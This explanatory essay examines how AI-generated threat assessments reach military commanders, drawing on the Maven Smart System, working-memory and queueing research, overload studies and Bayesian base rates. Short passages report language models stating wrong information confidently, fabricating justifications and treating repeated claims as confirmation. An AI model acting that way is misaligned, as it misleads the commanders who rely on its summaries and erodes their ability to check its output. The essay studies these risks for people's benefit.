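# Information overload and automation bias in military commanders who receive AI-generated threat assessments

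## What is an AI-generated threat assessment, and how does it reach a commander?

A threat assessment is a judgement about whether something is dangerous, its likely identity and intent, and how urgent the threat is. In an AI-generated assessment, software does some or all of this work. It finds an object in sensor data, labels it, estimates how dangerous it is and sometimes proposes a response. The assessment goes to a commander, the officer with authority to act on it, such as the captain of a warship or the head of a regional command.

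Militaries call this kind of software a decision-support system. It analyses data and offers labels, rankings or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) distinguishes these systems from automated weapons, which have some ability to select or engage targets by themselves, and counts many of the military uses of AI in recent wars as decision support. According to the essay, militaries want these systems because forces that see farther and strike faster have far more information to process. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a 2022 estimate by an executive of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's imagery.

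### From sensor to commander

In a hypothetical case, an aircraft with no flight plan approaches a defended coast, and a headquarters ashore has to decide whether it is a threat. Real systems differ in how many of the following steps they automate, and many automate only the earlier ones.

A threat assessment starts with detection. A radar picks up echoes from aircraft, but also from birds, rain and waves. Software keeps only the echoes above a set strength and links successive ones into a track, which is the system's record of one moving object. A high threshold reduces false tracks but misses faint objects. The commander sees the track as a symbol on a map and does not see the echoes that fell below the threshold.

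Other sensors then report on the same patch of sky: a second radar, a receiver that picks up the aircraft's own emissions, and a transponder query, an automatic radio challenge that civil and friendly aircraft normally answer with a code. Software works out which reports belong together and merges them into one track. If one radar puts the aircraft at 4,000 metres and the other at 5,500, the merged track shows a single height and omits the disagreement, which might have indicated two aircraft.

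Next the software classifies the track. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross's response to a report it had commissioned, contrasts fixed rules with machine learning. A fixed rule might label any aircraft "suspect" if it gives no transponder reply and flies outside the civil air routes. The same input always produces the same label, and an officer can look up why. A trained classifier derives its criteria from labelled examples, including strike aircraft, airliners and drones, and measures how closely the track resembles them. Those criteria are harder to show to a user and test than fixed rules. If the examples did not include the aircraft's type, the classifier may give it the label of the nearest type they did include.

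The label comes with a confidence score. The classifier might give 70% to "strike aircraft", 25% to "business jet" and 5% to everything else. If the display shows only the top label, it omits the 25% chance that the aircraft is a business jet. It also omits the reason for the doubt, which could be a real resemblance between the two types or a poor radar return. The scores are reliable only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that labels with a score of 70% prove right about 70% of the time.

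The aircraft is one of perhaps forty tracks, and software ranks them by a threat score that combines speed, heading, label and distance from what the force is defending. The commander sees the order but not the weights or the gaps between scores, so a track that barely leads looks the same as one that leads by a long way. A wrong label from the classification step also pushes the aircraft up the list, and the high rank then looks like further evidence of danger.

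A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can turn the list and the intelligence reports around it into a short paragraph, such as "A probable strike aircraft is approaching from the north-west and has not answered radio calls." In such prose, the heading, which a sensor measured, reads just like the aircraft type, which a program inferred. The reader does not see most of the underlying reports. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

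The final element is a recommended action, such as sending up two fighters or readying a missile battery. In an example from the ICRC, the output gives 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and names long-range artillery as the best response. Such an output combines several judgements that different people used to make, and the ICRC worries that the person at the end of the process can do little more than approve or refuse. The screen may never show options that the software considered and rejected, such as watching for another minute.

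### Five forms of output

A commander seldom sees all of these steps. What arrives is usually one of five things.

| Form | In the case of the aircraft | What usually produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Track label | "Suspect" or "strike aircraft" beside a symbol | Fixed rules in older air-defence systems; trained classifiers for images and video |
| Alert | A tone and a flashing symbol when the aircraft crosses a set line | Mostly fixed rules; sometimes a trained detector of unusual behaviour |
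| Ranked target list | First place among forty tracks | A scoring formula, which may take in a classifier's labels |
| Written assessment | A paragraph on identity, intent and urgency | A language model, or a human analyst |
| Proposed course of action | "Intercept with two fighters" | Rules and optimisation for matching weapons to targets; language models for broader plans |

The lower rows are harder to check. An operator can compare a track label with the radar picture, but no sensor measures intent. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) explain that software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because its flight follows known physical laws and good data exist. Human decisions follow no such laws, and the paper notes that researchers have adequately validated few military models that aren't based on physics. It also cautions about language-model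 products whose makers present them as all-purpose assistants that can identify enemy units, analyse intelligence and generate courses of action. Without clear limits, users are likely to rely on these products for tasks on which nobody has tested them.

### The people in between

Several people usually share the work of human review, which means checking a machine's output before anyone acts on it. In an air-defence post, console operators watch the tracks and correct the labels, and a supervising officer decides which tracks to bring to the commander. In a headquarters that plans strikes, imagery analysts confirm or reject the software's labels, staff officers match targets with weapons, and military lawyers advise on whether an attack would be lawful. The ICRC holds that people must make that legal judgement, including whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and that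 they and their commanders are accountable for it.

*Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, a US Air Force account by Orban from the time of the 2003 Iraq war, describes the American cell that handled urgent targets. Its 25 members came from several services and allied forces. One officer coordinated the tracks of objects on the ground, another coordinated attacks, and a third directed operations and spoke to the forces in the field. The cell also had to work with the other planners in the air operations centre before any attack.

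People in this kind of chain can catch a machine's mistakes. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that soldiers in a US Army corps switched off algorithms when they noticed a drop in accuracy. But the chain can also hide mistakes, because once an analyst has accepted a label, the commander receives it as the analyst's finding and may not know that software proposed it.

### Terms for what can go wrong

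Information overload occurs when a person receives more relevant information than they can use in the time available, so any more either doesn't help or does harm. For example, a watch officer following sixty tracks on a screen and four radio channels might miss the one call that would have identified an approaching aircraft.

Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. For example, a captain might notice a new contact, realise that it is a patrol aircraft shadowing the convoy and expect it to turn for home within ten minutes because it must be short of fuel.

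Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) follows earlier research in dividing the errors this bias causes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong output, as when an officer approves a strike on a lorry because the software labelled it a rocket launcher. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when a sentry with a clear view of a drone does nothing because no alert sounded.

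Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. A person rejects a machine's correct output in favour of their own or someone else's judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their reading, the crew did so after setting aside correct output from the ship's Aegis combat system.

### The Maven Smart System, and 20 people against 2,000

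The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the American military's main decision-support platform and is unusually well documented. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply computer vision, software that picks out objects in images, to drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. According to CSIS, the system combines many data feeds on a single map; at US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, there were 179 in 2024. Possible targets in satellite or drone images appear inside yellow boxes, and analysts confirm or reject the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, see how the software ranks them, and order the strike from the same screen.

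Language models, which came later, answer typed questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help to develop courses of action. They do not find the targets in the imagery, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the project. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says they speed up the processes that lead to a decision.

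The best-known figure for how many staff Maven saves comes from Probasco's study of the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice and developed the system through a series of exercises. Probasco, a researcher at CSET, wrote that the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 urgent-target cell, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". She relied on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and on one exercise that her team watched. The study doesn't report the number of targets, times or error rates for either group.

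Air Force records from 2003 make the difference look smaller. By Orban's account, the cell itself had 25 people. The figure of 2,000 is close to the staff of the entire air operations centre around it, which had 1,966 people on 21 March according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical report on the air war. That centre ran a campaign of about 41,000 flights, and urgent targets were a small part of its work. The report lists 156 missions against leaders, terrorists and suspected weapons of mass destruction, and 686 against other mobile or important targets, or about 28 a day over the 30 days it covers. If 2,000 is the whole centre, the two targeting cells were nearly the same size.

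The software probably still saves some labour. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled in an interview quoted by CSIS that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, so software that gathers the data would free much of the supporting labour. But the comparison is between staff numbers in exercises and in a war, and Kahn and colleagues cite it for a different claim, a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately. It also doesn't show whether the 20 people judged the targets as well as their predecessors did. The army wants to do much more than match its earlier performance. Probasco reports a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target, or one every 3.6 seconds.

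### Uses at the end of 2026

Maven had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, twice as many as in January, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). American forces used it to choose and strike targets in that year's war with Iran. Its core functions are still command and control, battlefield awareness and combining intelligence, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), which also reports that the Pentagon would not confirm who now directs the programme.

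Maven is also spreading into ordinary staff work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told reporters that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Its uses include logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*. The Marine Corps has brought in an AI tool for operational reports (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*). Other armed forces have their own systems. Kahn and colleagues list Ukraine's Delta and Kropyva, which gather battlefield sensor data and offer recommendations, and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which generated recommendations for targets in Gaza.

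The language model inside Maven was Anthropic's Claude until a dispute over the terms of military use led the Pentagon to order its removal. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work to other models within weeks. An officer who had learned how far to trust one model's summaries would have to learn this again with its replacement.

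## How much can one commander take in and check?

The US Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour leaves 3.6 seconds for each one. Whether people can work at close to that pace depends on cognitive bottlenecks, the stages of thought whose limited capacity sets the speed of the whole decision. Psychologists have measured several of these bottlenecks, mostly in laboratory tasks that last a few seconds, so the results apply only roughly to a headquarters. They still help explain why adding sensors, feeds and software may not increase the amount of information a commander uses.

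### What a person can hold in mind

Working memory keeps a few items ready for immediate use, such as a grid reference that a watch officer has just heard and is about to type. Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) popularized the idea that people can hold about seven items. Miller did not insist on the number, and suspected that its match with other well-known sevens, such as the days of the week, was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". His more durable point was that people can hold more by grouping small items into larger ones, known as chunks.

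Later evidence points to a lower figure. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, gathered results from many kinds of memory test and concluded that people hold three to five chunks, and about four on average. Cowan defines a chunk as a set of ideas linked strongly to one another and much more weakly to anything else in mind. The twelve letters FBICBSIBMIRS form only four chunks for someone who notices the names of two American agencies and two companies. Similarly, an experienced officer may see four fighters in a familiar formation as one chunk where a novice sees four aircraft. Training can therefore increase how much an officer holds in mind even if the number of chunks stays the same.

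However, grouping takes time. Cowan argues that the limit appears most clearly when material arrives too fast for people to group or rehearse it, because each item then takes up its own place in memory. If the same happens in an operations room, staff can hold less in memory during a mass raid, when they have the most tracks to follow. People also have more difficulty when the items keep changing. Tests that require them to keep replacing the oldest item in memory with the newest can be difficult even with three items.

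Psychologists still dispute what causes the limit, and Cowan answers seven rival views. Some researchers think that memories fade with time rather than run out of room. Others think that each type of material has its own limit. If so, an officer could take in more by hearing some of it and seeing the rest. Under either view, nobody could hold forty tracks in memory. The display holds the tracks, so the officer needs memory only for the current comparison, but comparing two aircraft by speed, height, heading and label already involves eight values.

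Miller also described a limit on telling signals apart, which he measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives. As experimenters add tones for a listener to identify, the information in the listener's answers rises and then levels off at what Miller calls the channel capacity. For pitch, the capacity is about 2.5 bits, or six tones. Operators would probably confuse the warnings on a console that used fifteen pitches, even in a quiet room.

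### One choice at a time

A commander who has the right facts in mind must still choose what to do, and people seem able to make only one choice at a time. The evidence comes from a simple experiment that psychologists have repeated in many forms since the 1930s. A person presses a key when a light appears and says a word when a tone sounds a moment later. If the tone comes very soon after the light, the spoken response is delayed, often by several hundred milliseconds. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, reviewed these experiments and found the delay in very different pairs of actions, including hand and eye movements, hand movements and speech, and speech and foot movements.

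Pashler's explanation divides each task into perceiving the signal, choosing a response and carrying it out. A person can perceive or act on one signal while choosing a response to another, but can make only one choice at a time. Suppose that perceiving takes 100 milliseconds and choosing takes 300. If the light comes on at time 0, the first choice runs from 100 to 400. If the tone sounds at 100, the person has perceived it by 200 but cannot start the second choice until 400, a delay of 200 milliseconds. If the tone sounds 50 milliseconds earlier, the delay grows by 50. Experiments often find close to this one-for-one increase. A competing theory holds that people divide their mental capacity between the tasks. That should slow both responses, but in many experiments the first hardly slows.

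The bottleneck model also predicts that anything that prolongs the first choice will delay the second by the same amount. Pashler compares this to a bank with one teller, where one customer's long transaction holds up the next. By this reasoning, a hard decision about one aircraft delays an easy decision about the next, however well the staff have presented both. But the laboratory tasks usually take less than a second, and Pashler says only that the model might apply to complex work. A commander with several minutes can switch between problems, take notes and delegate. Practice also helps, although the delay sometimes persists after a great deal of it.

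### About ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the whole human process from perception to action runs at about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove each second. In one of Zheng and Meister's examples, a skilled typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. Pressing a key harder adds nothing to the rate because it doesn't change the text.

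Other activities give similar results. A champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards after looking at it for 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2 to the power of 226 possible orders, so the champion took in 226 bits at about 18 bits per second. Playing StarCraft, a video game in which players direct many units around a map, is probably the closest of these tasks to a commander's work, and a professional player reaches about 10 bits per second. The rate is about 5 bits per second in laboratory tests where people choose between several responses, 28 to 45 for reading, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. *Vision* (2025) cites a comparable estimate from the 1950s, that people recognise about 40 bits of visual information per second.

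The senses collect far more information than people use. Zheng and Meister calculate that the colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so behaviour uses roughly one part in 100 million. A tenfold difference in processing speed between tasks matters little at that scale, but in an operations room even a twofold difference may decide whether a crew keeps up. Each new data feed in a system such as Maven adds information without changing how fast anyone can use it.

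Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate omits the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told *The New York Times*, as quoted in the blog post *Humans (seem to) process information at 10 bits per second* (2024). He and a colleague replied to the estimate in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). But he called the argument for the estimate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Since threat assessment is largely conscious work, his objection matters less for a commander at a screen than for a pilot in a dogfight.

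A bigger difficulty for military use is that the bits-per-second figure does not convert into decisions per second. Picking one of forty equally likely tracks takes only 5.3 bits, but nobody can reliably find the dangerous one in half a second, because most of the work is gathering and comparing evidence. The calculation is more useful for estimating the minimum time a review needs. By Zheng and Meister's method, a 60-word written assessment contains about 300 bits and would take about 7 to 11 seconds to read at the rates they give. A reviewer with 3.6 seconds could not finish reading it, let alone compare it with the radar picture.

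Expert typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters, because much of their speed comes from knowing what is likely to follow. An officer's speed probably depends on familiar patterns in the same way, which gives an enemy a strong reason to break those patterns.

People are also poor judges of how much they have looked at. According to *Vision*, the eyes jump about 180 times a minute, yet people typically report no more than 10 or 20 jumps. Zheng and Meister add that a scene feels sharp to its edges, although people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. An officer looking at a full map can easily feel that they have seen all of it.

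### Human review as a queue

If demanding decisions go through one at a time, assessments waiting for human review form a queue like the one at Pashler's bank. Two rates determine how long they wait. Let λ be the number of assessments that arrive per hour and μ the number that a reviewer can check per hour. The share of the time that the reviewer is busy, called utilisation, is λ/μ. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the mean time from an assessment's arrival to the end of its check is

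T = 1/(μ − λ).

When a new assessment arrives, an average of L others are ahead of it. It has to wait for those checks and then its own, so T = (L + 1)/μ. Over a long period, the average number present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average stay, so L = λT. Combining these gives T = (λT + 1)/μ, which rearranges to the formula T = 1/(μ − λ). The delay therefore depends on the gap between the checking rate μ and the arrival rate λ, which is small when the reviewer is busy.

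The table shows the results for a reviewer who can make 50 checks an hour, or one every 72 seconds.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average number present | Mean time to a completed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 1 | 2.4 minutes |
| 35 | 70% | 2.3 | 4 minutes |
| 40 | 80% | 4 | 6 minutes |
| 45 | 90% | 9 | 12 minutes |
| 48 | 96% | 24 | 30 minutes |
| 55 | 110% | Grows without end | Grows without end |

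Going from 40 to 48 assessments an hour adds a fifth to the work but makes the delay five times as long, raising it from 6 minutes to 30. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 90 kilometres during the shorter delay and 450 during the longer one. If 55 assessments arrive each hour, the reviewer falls behind by five an hour, and about 40 are waiting after an eight-hour shift.

To stop the backlog from growing, the reviewer has to cut each check from 72 seconds to about 65, which is barely enough to match the rate of arrivals. At exactly 65 seconds, the mean delay would eventually settle at about 2.6 hours. Getting it back to 6 minutes would take checks of about 55 seconds. To keep up, the reviewer therefore has to hurry more than the averages suggest, and time pressure can also change how much people rely on the machine.

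By the same arithmetic, 1,000 decisions an hour would fully occupy roughly 20 people if each decision took 72 seconds of one person's attention. The army corps that Probasco studied had about 20 people in its whole targeting cell, and they had other work to do. The 72 seconds is only an assumption, but to reach the goal, the cell would have to check much faster, share the work more widely or let some outputs through with little review.

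The model's own assumptions are strict:

- One reviewer handles one assessment at a time.
- Assessments arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate.
- Checks vary in length, with many short ones and a few very long ones, around an average that never changes.
- The queue can grow to any length, and no assessment expires.
- The reviewer doesn't tire, speed up or take a break.

Some of these make the result too pessimistic. If every check took the same 72 seconds, the mean delay at 48 arrivals an hour would fall from 30 minutes to about 16. Two reviewers sharing a single queue could handle 55 arrivals an hour with a mean delay of less than two minutes. But a second reviewer helps only with checks that either person may make, and decisions reserved for the commander would still have to wait for the commander.

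The assumption of independent arrivals, by contrast, underestimates the queue. One flock of birds or one swarm of decoys can set off many alerts together, and bursts make queues longer than a steady stream with the same average. Assessments also expire, because aircraft arrive and vehicles drive away. In a real headquarters the backlog would therefore not grow forever, but many items would go unchecked until it was too late to act on them.

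Staff can reduce the harm from delays by reviewing urgent items first. But ranking doesn't speed up the reviewer, so the items at the bottom of the list wait longest, including any real threat the software has ranked too low.

The formula also leaves out time lost before anyone notices that an item needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, studied this in simulations of one person supervising several drones. A drone may wait because its operator is busy with another or has lost track of what it is doing (a loss of situation awareness). Counting these waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because of lost situation awareness. Cummings and Mitchell also modelled a highly automated system that called on the operator only for exceptions, and delays from lost situation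 awareness still reduced the operator's capacity by 36%.

Estimates of how many machines one person can supervise vary widely. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study of self-driving cars, found figures from 2 to 12 in earlier work and attributed much of the disagreement to experiments that mixed watching with intervening. In its own experiment, 24 people watched 3 to 9 simulated cars without intervening. Stewart Birrell of Coventry University said five was enough to keep operations efficient without overwhelming the operator. Someone who has to judge each vehicle's intentions and decide whether to attack it would presumably manage fewer.

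### Why 70% busy may already be too busy

In the model, a reviewer checks as well at 90% utilisation as at 50%. The best-known military evidence against this is a 2007 study of missile retargeting by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent targets as these appeared, while also doing secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three performance measures, and their situation awareness also declined.

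Cummings and Guerlain also recorded the percentage of time each person was busy. They proposed that performance can be expected to fall significantly when people are busy more than 70% of the time, which is in line with earlier work on air traffic control. They also noted a parallel with studies in which controllers did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

A limit below 100% makes sense because an operator needs some free time to scan the display, notice changes such as another item becoming urgent, and think ahead. In the example above, the reviewer reaches 70% at 35 arrivals an hour. At 55 arrivals, the reviewer would have to finish each check in about 46 seconds to stay within that limit. Under the same limit, the hypothetical force making 1,000 decisions an hour would need 29 reviewers instead of 20.

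But 70% is a rule of thumb from a few simulated tasks. Busy time is easiest to measure when people click, type or talk, and an officer studying a doubtful radar return may be working hard without doing any of these. Adding missiles also gave the sailors more to remember and more interruptions, so the experiment cannot show that busy time itself caused the decline. A commander with one hard decision to make might be overloaded at 40%, while a clerk doing routine checks might cope at 85%. Very light workloads are also a problem because people get bored.

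### When more relevant information stops helping

The queue model also assumes that the information reviewed in each check is already decided. A reviewer could spend 72 seconds on a single report about an aircraft or divide that time among nine reports. Commanders usually want all nine, and since the 1990s much of American military planning has assumed that sharing information more widely leads to better decisions.

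Harold Schroder, Michael Driver and Siegfried Streufert argued in *Human Information Processing* (1967) that as people receive more information, their thinking becomes richer up to a point and then poorer, forming an upside-down U on a graph. They expected people who are good at combining different points of view to reach a higher peak. Later writers on information overload extended the curve to the quality of decisions.

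The inverted U combines two claims, that extra information eventually stops helping and that it then does harm. Evidence for the first is fairly common. In one study, participants who had more facts about American and German cities ranked them by size no more accurately. Evidence of harm is patchier. Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn (2009) asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, and those who could call up every type of forecast information did worse than those given a more limited selection. Chewning and Harrell (1990) gave people four, six or eight indicators of a company's financial health, and only about a third showed signs of overload, ignoring some indicators and judging less consistently.

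Whether a study finds information overload can depend on how the data are analyzed. In the 1970s Jacob Jacoby and colleagues reported that shoppers chose worse when packages carried more information. Edward Russo reanalyzed their data and concluded that more information had helped.

The hypothesis is also hard to refute. The amount of information at which performance peaks depends on the person, the task, the time available and the layout of the display, and no theory predicts it. If performance rises throughout an experiment, the amounts tested may all have been below the peak, and if it stays flat, they may have fallen on either side of it. The curve is a reasonable warning that a peak exists somewhere, but a designer cannot use it to decide how many reports to put on a screen.

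### One, five or nine reports

A team from the US Army Research Laboratory, two universities and a company published a more direct military test in 2016. In their first experiment, 24 civilian employees of the laboratory played a simulated manhunt on a map of 14 by 14 squares. A new target appeared every 15 seconds and stayed in place. Players could not see the targets, but they received text reports of their positions and could send any of four units to capture them.

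Each report had a 50% chance of naming the right square. Otherwise it named a square directly above, below or beside it. Players received one, five or nine reports per target, depending on the round, all within 16 seconds. The extra reports could help them locate the target. For example, if one report put it at C7 and another at C9, it had to be at C8. With nine reports, the correct square would appear 4.5 times on average and each of its neighbours only about once, so players could usually find it just by counting.

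The extra reports did not help the players. On average they captured a target in 19.1 seconds with one report, 21.1 with five and 21.1 with nine, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers then gave the same reports to an "ideal observer", a program that combined them perfectly and moved its units under the same rules as the players. The program was much faster with five reports than with one, and improved less between five and nine.

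The program did better with nine reports than with one, so the extra reports contained useful information. Limited working memory probably doesn't explain why the players showed no similar gain, because every report stayed on the screen. They seem to have lacked the time or ability to combine the reports while directing four units and watching for the next target. Some may have sent a unit on the first report and moved on, and the capture times don't distinguish players who couldn't use the other reports from those who didn't try. The results support a levelling-off in performance more than a decline, but with only 24 players and wide variation between them, the experiment could have missed a small benefit or harm from the extra reports.

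A second experiment used 28 pairs of university students. In each pair, one student played the intelligence officer, who read the reports and marked likely positions on the map, and the other played the operations officer, who moved the units. Half of the pairs shared all information. In the other half, only the intelligence officer saw the reports, and only the operations officer saw updates on unit movements and captures.

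Sharing everything did not significantly change the pairs' speed, but it lowered their self-rated situation awareness from 3.32 to 3.04 on a four-point scale, and their trust in each other from 3.76 to 3.42. The researchers suggest that players who could see their partner's information began to second-guess the partner's decisions. Pairs that shared everything also took longer to capture targets in rounds where the operations officer acted well before the intelligence officer on some targets and long after on others. The researchers took this as a sign that operations officers were doing both jobs and falling behind. The self-ratings may partly reflect lower confidence, however, since people often describe their own awareness poorly after the event.

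The second experiment also tested labels that told players how far to trust each of two sources. One source was right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Pairs took 13.2 seconds per target with no labels, 11.2 with correct labels and 17.0 with reversed labels. Only the slowdown from reversed labels was statistically clear. The game's sources were simple text feeds, but a badly calibrated confidence score similarly misleads a commander about how far to trust an assessment.

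These players were office workers and students without years of practice at the task. In *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making*, Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella (1998) studied 29 senior Israeli Air Force commanders who had that experience. The commanders took part in 74 sessions in total on a simulator built to train them to defend against an air attack. They assigned airborne and standby aircraft, sending or diverting them to intercept intruders. The researchers varied whether the display was complete and whether the commanders had limited time to decide.

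Complete information usually improved the commanders' results, which counts against a general rule that less information is better. The only exception was that it did not help mid-level field commanders when they were short of time. Top strategic commanders did benefit from it under time pressure, and they also tended to change their earlier decisions less often. Time pressure usually made performance worse.

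Experience could explain the difference between the ranks, if senior officers recognise larger patterns and so fit more into each chunk of memory. But promotion may also select people who already work this way, and 29 commanders are too few to tell. The comparison was also between an incomplete picture and a complete one, which differs from adding a ninth report to eight, because a missing fact can be worth much more than another version of a known one. The Israeli and American results suggest that relevant information helps when it fills a gap and people have time to use it.

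### Confidence grows faster than accuracy

Extra information can also make people more confident in a judgement without making it more accurate. Stuart Oskamp showed this in 1965 with 32 judges, including practising clinical psychologists. They read the life story of a real patient in four instalments and answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him after each one. Random guessing would have got 20% right. The judges' accuracy rose from 26% after the first instalment to 28% after the last, while the accuracy they expected rose from 33% to 53%.

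Paul Slovic tested eight experienced horse-racing handicappers, who predict race results for a living. He let them choose the facts they considered most useful and gave them 5, then 10, 20 and 40 facts about each race. Their average accuracy stayed about the same, but their confidence, which roughly matched their accuracy at five facts, rose with every addition. Richards Heuer later used the study to teach CIA intelligence analysts that they often need extra information less than they think.

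Both tasks were hard to predict, and the later facts may have added little new information. More information can be more useful to a commander when another radar or a transponder reply could settle an aircraft's identity. But five reports based on the same radar return can feel like five confirmations, and a commander who asks for a sixth may order the attack more confidently without having better evidence.

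## How far should one AI warning change a commander's mind?

How far a warning should change a commander's mind depends partly on what the commander already had reason to believe. Bayes' rule combines that prior belief with the evidence from the warning. Commanders don't work through the rule during a raid, but it gives a standard for judging their response to a warning and shows which facts they need.

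### One flag, two base rates

If a system flags 99% of hostile aircraft and 1% of harmless ones, the probability that a flagged aircraft is hostile also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all assessed tracks that are real threats. That probability is therefore not necessarily 99%.

Suppose a system flags 99% of hostile aircraft and 1% of harmless ones. If 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, 100,000 tracks include 100 hostile aircraft and 99,900 harmless ones. The system flags 99 of the hostile aircraft and 999 of the harmless ones, so only 99 of its 1,098 flags, or 9%, are correct. If 1 track in 20 is hostile, the same system flags 4,950 hostile aircraft and 950 harmless ones, so 84% of its flags are correct.

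In general, if H stands for "hostile" and F for "flagged", Bayes' rule is

P(H given F) = P(F given H) × P(H) / [P(F given H) × P(H) + P(F given not H) × P(not H)].

The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag is 99 times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for a harmless one, so it multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 99, the likelihood ratio. Odds of 1 to 999 become 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10.

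A 9% chance that an aircraft is hostile is far too low to justify shooting, but it is 90 times the chance before the flag and would usually justify a closer look, such as a radio call or a check with a second sensor. The absence of a flag is also evidence, since at the lower base rate only about 1 unflagged aircraft in 99,000 is hostile.

### When a second flag adds nothing

If another system also flags the aircraft, the odds rise by another factor of 99 and become 9,801 to 999, which raises the chance of a threat from 9% to about 91%. This assumes independent errors, meaning that the second system is no more likely to flag a harmless aircraft that the first wrongly flagged than any other harmless aircraft. If the second system only repeats the first one's data, the chance stays at 9%.

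Most real cases probably fall in between. Suppose the second system still catches 99% of hostile aircraft but repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms. An aircraft that both systems flag then has a 50% chance of being hostile. If the second system repeats half of the false alarms, the chance is only 16%.

Several AI products can seem to confirm one another when they all depend on one sensor. An aircraft's label, its high threat ranking and a paragraph describing a probable attack may all come from one classifier's reading of one radar return. A shared database creates the same problem. If an entry is out of date, as reportedly happened before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, every product that uses it repeats the error.

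Using several language models doesn't solve this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation of r, combining them is worth about N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Models from different companies also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 among people, so the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

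More capable models may not be more independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. It also reports that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time.

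A language model that summarises reports can also treat repetition as confirmation. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites a finding that models normally favour institutional sources over individuals and social media, but that this reverses when the less credible source's claim appears several times. Confirmation should come from a separate source, such as a transponder reply or a pilot who has seen the aircraft.

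### Why a crisis unsettles every term

The calculation needs a base rate, a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. A force can estimate all three from its records and tests in peacetime, but a crisis changes them all at once.

If war may have begun, the base rate of hostile aircraft rises by an unknown amount. They could be ten or a thousand times as common as they were last week. Past frequencies are then a poor guide, so a commander has to judge what the enemy would plausibly do. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reasoned this way in 1983, when he doubted that a real American attack would begin with only five missiles.

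Opponents also try to change the other two numbers. They can fly an attack along a civil air route so that it looks harmless, or send decoys to cause false alarms. CSET lists deception among the causes of skewed military data and adds that data about war are scarce. Harmless traffic also changes as airliners divert and jamming disrupts navigation.

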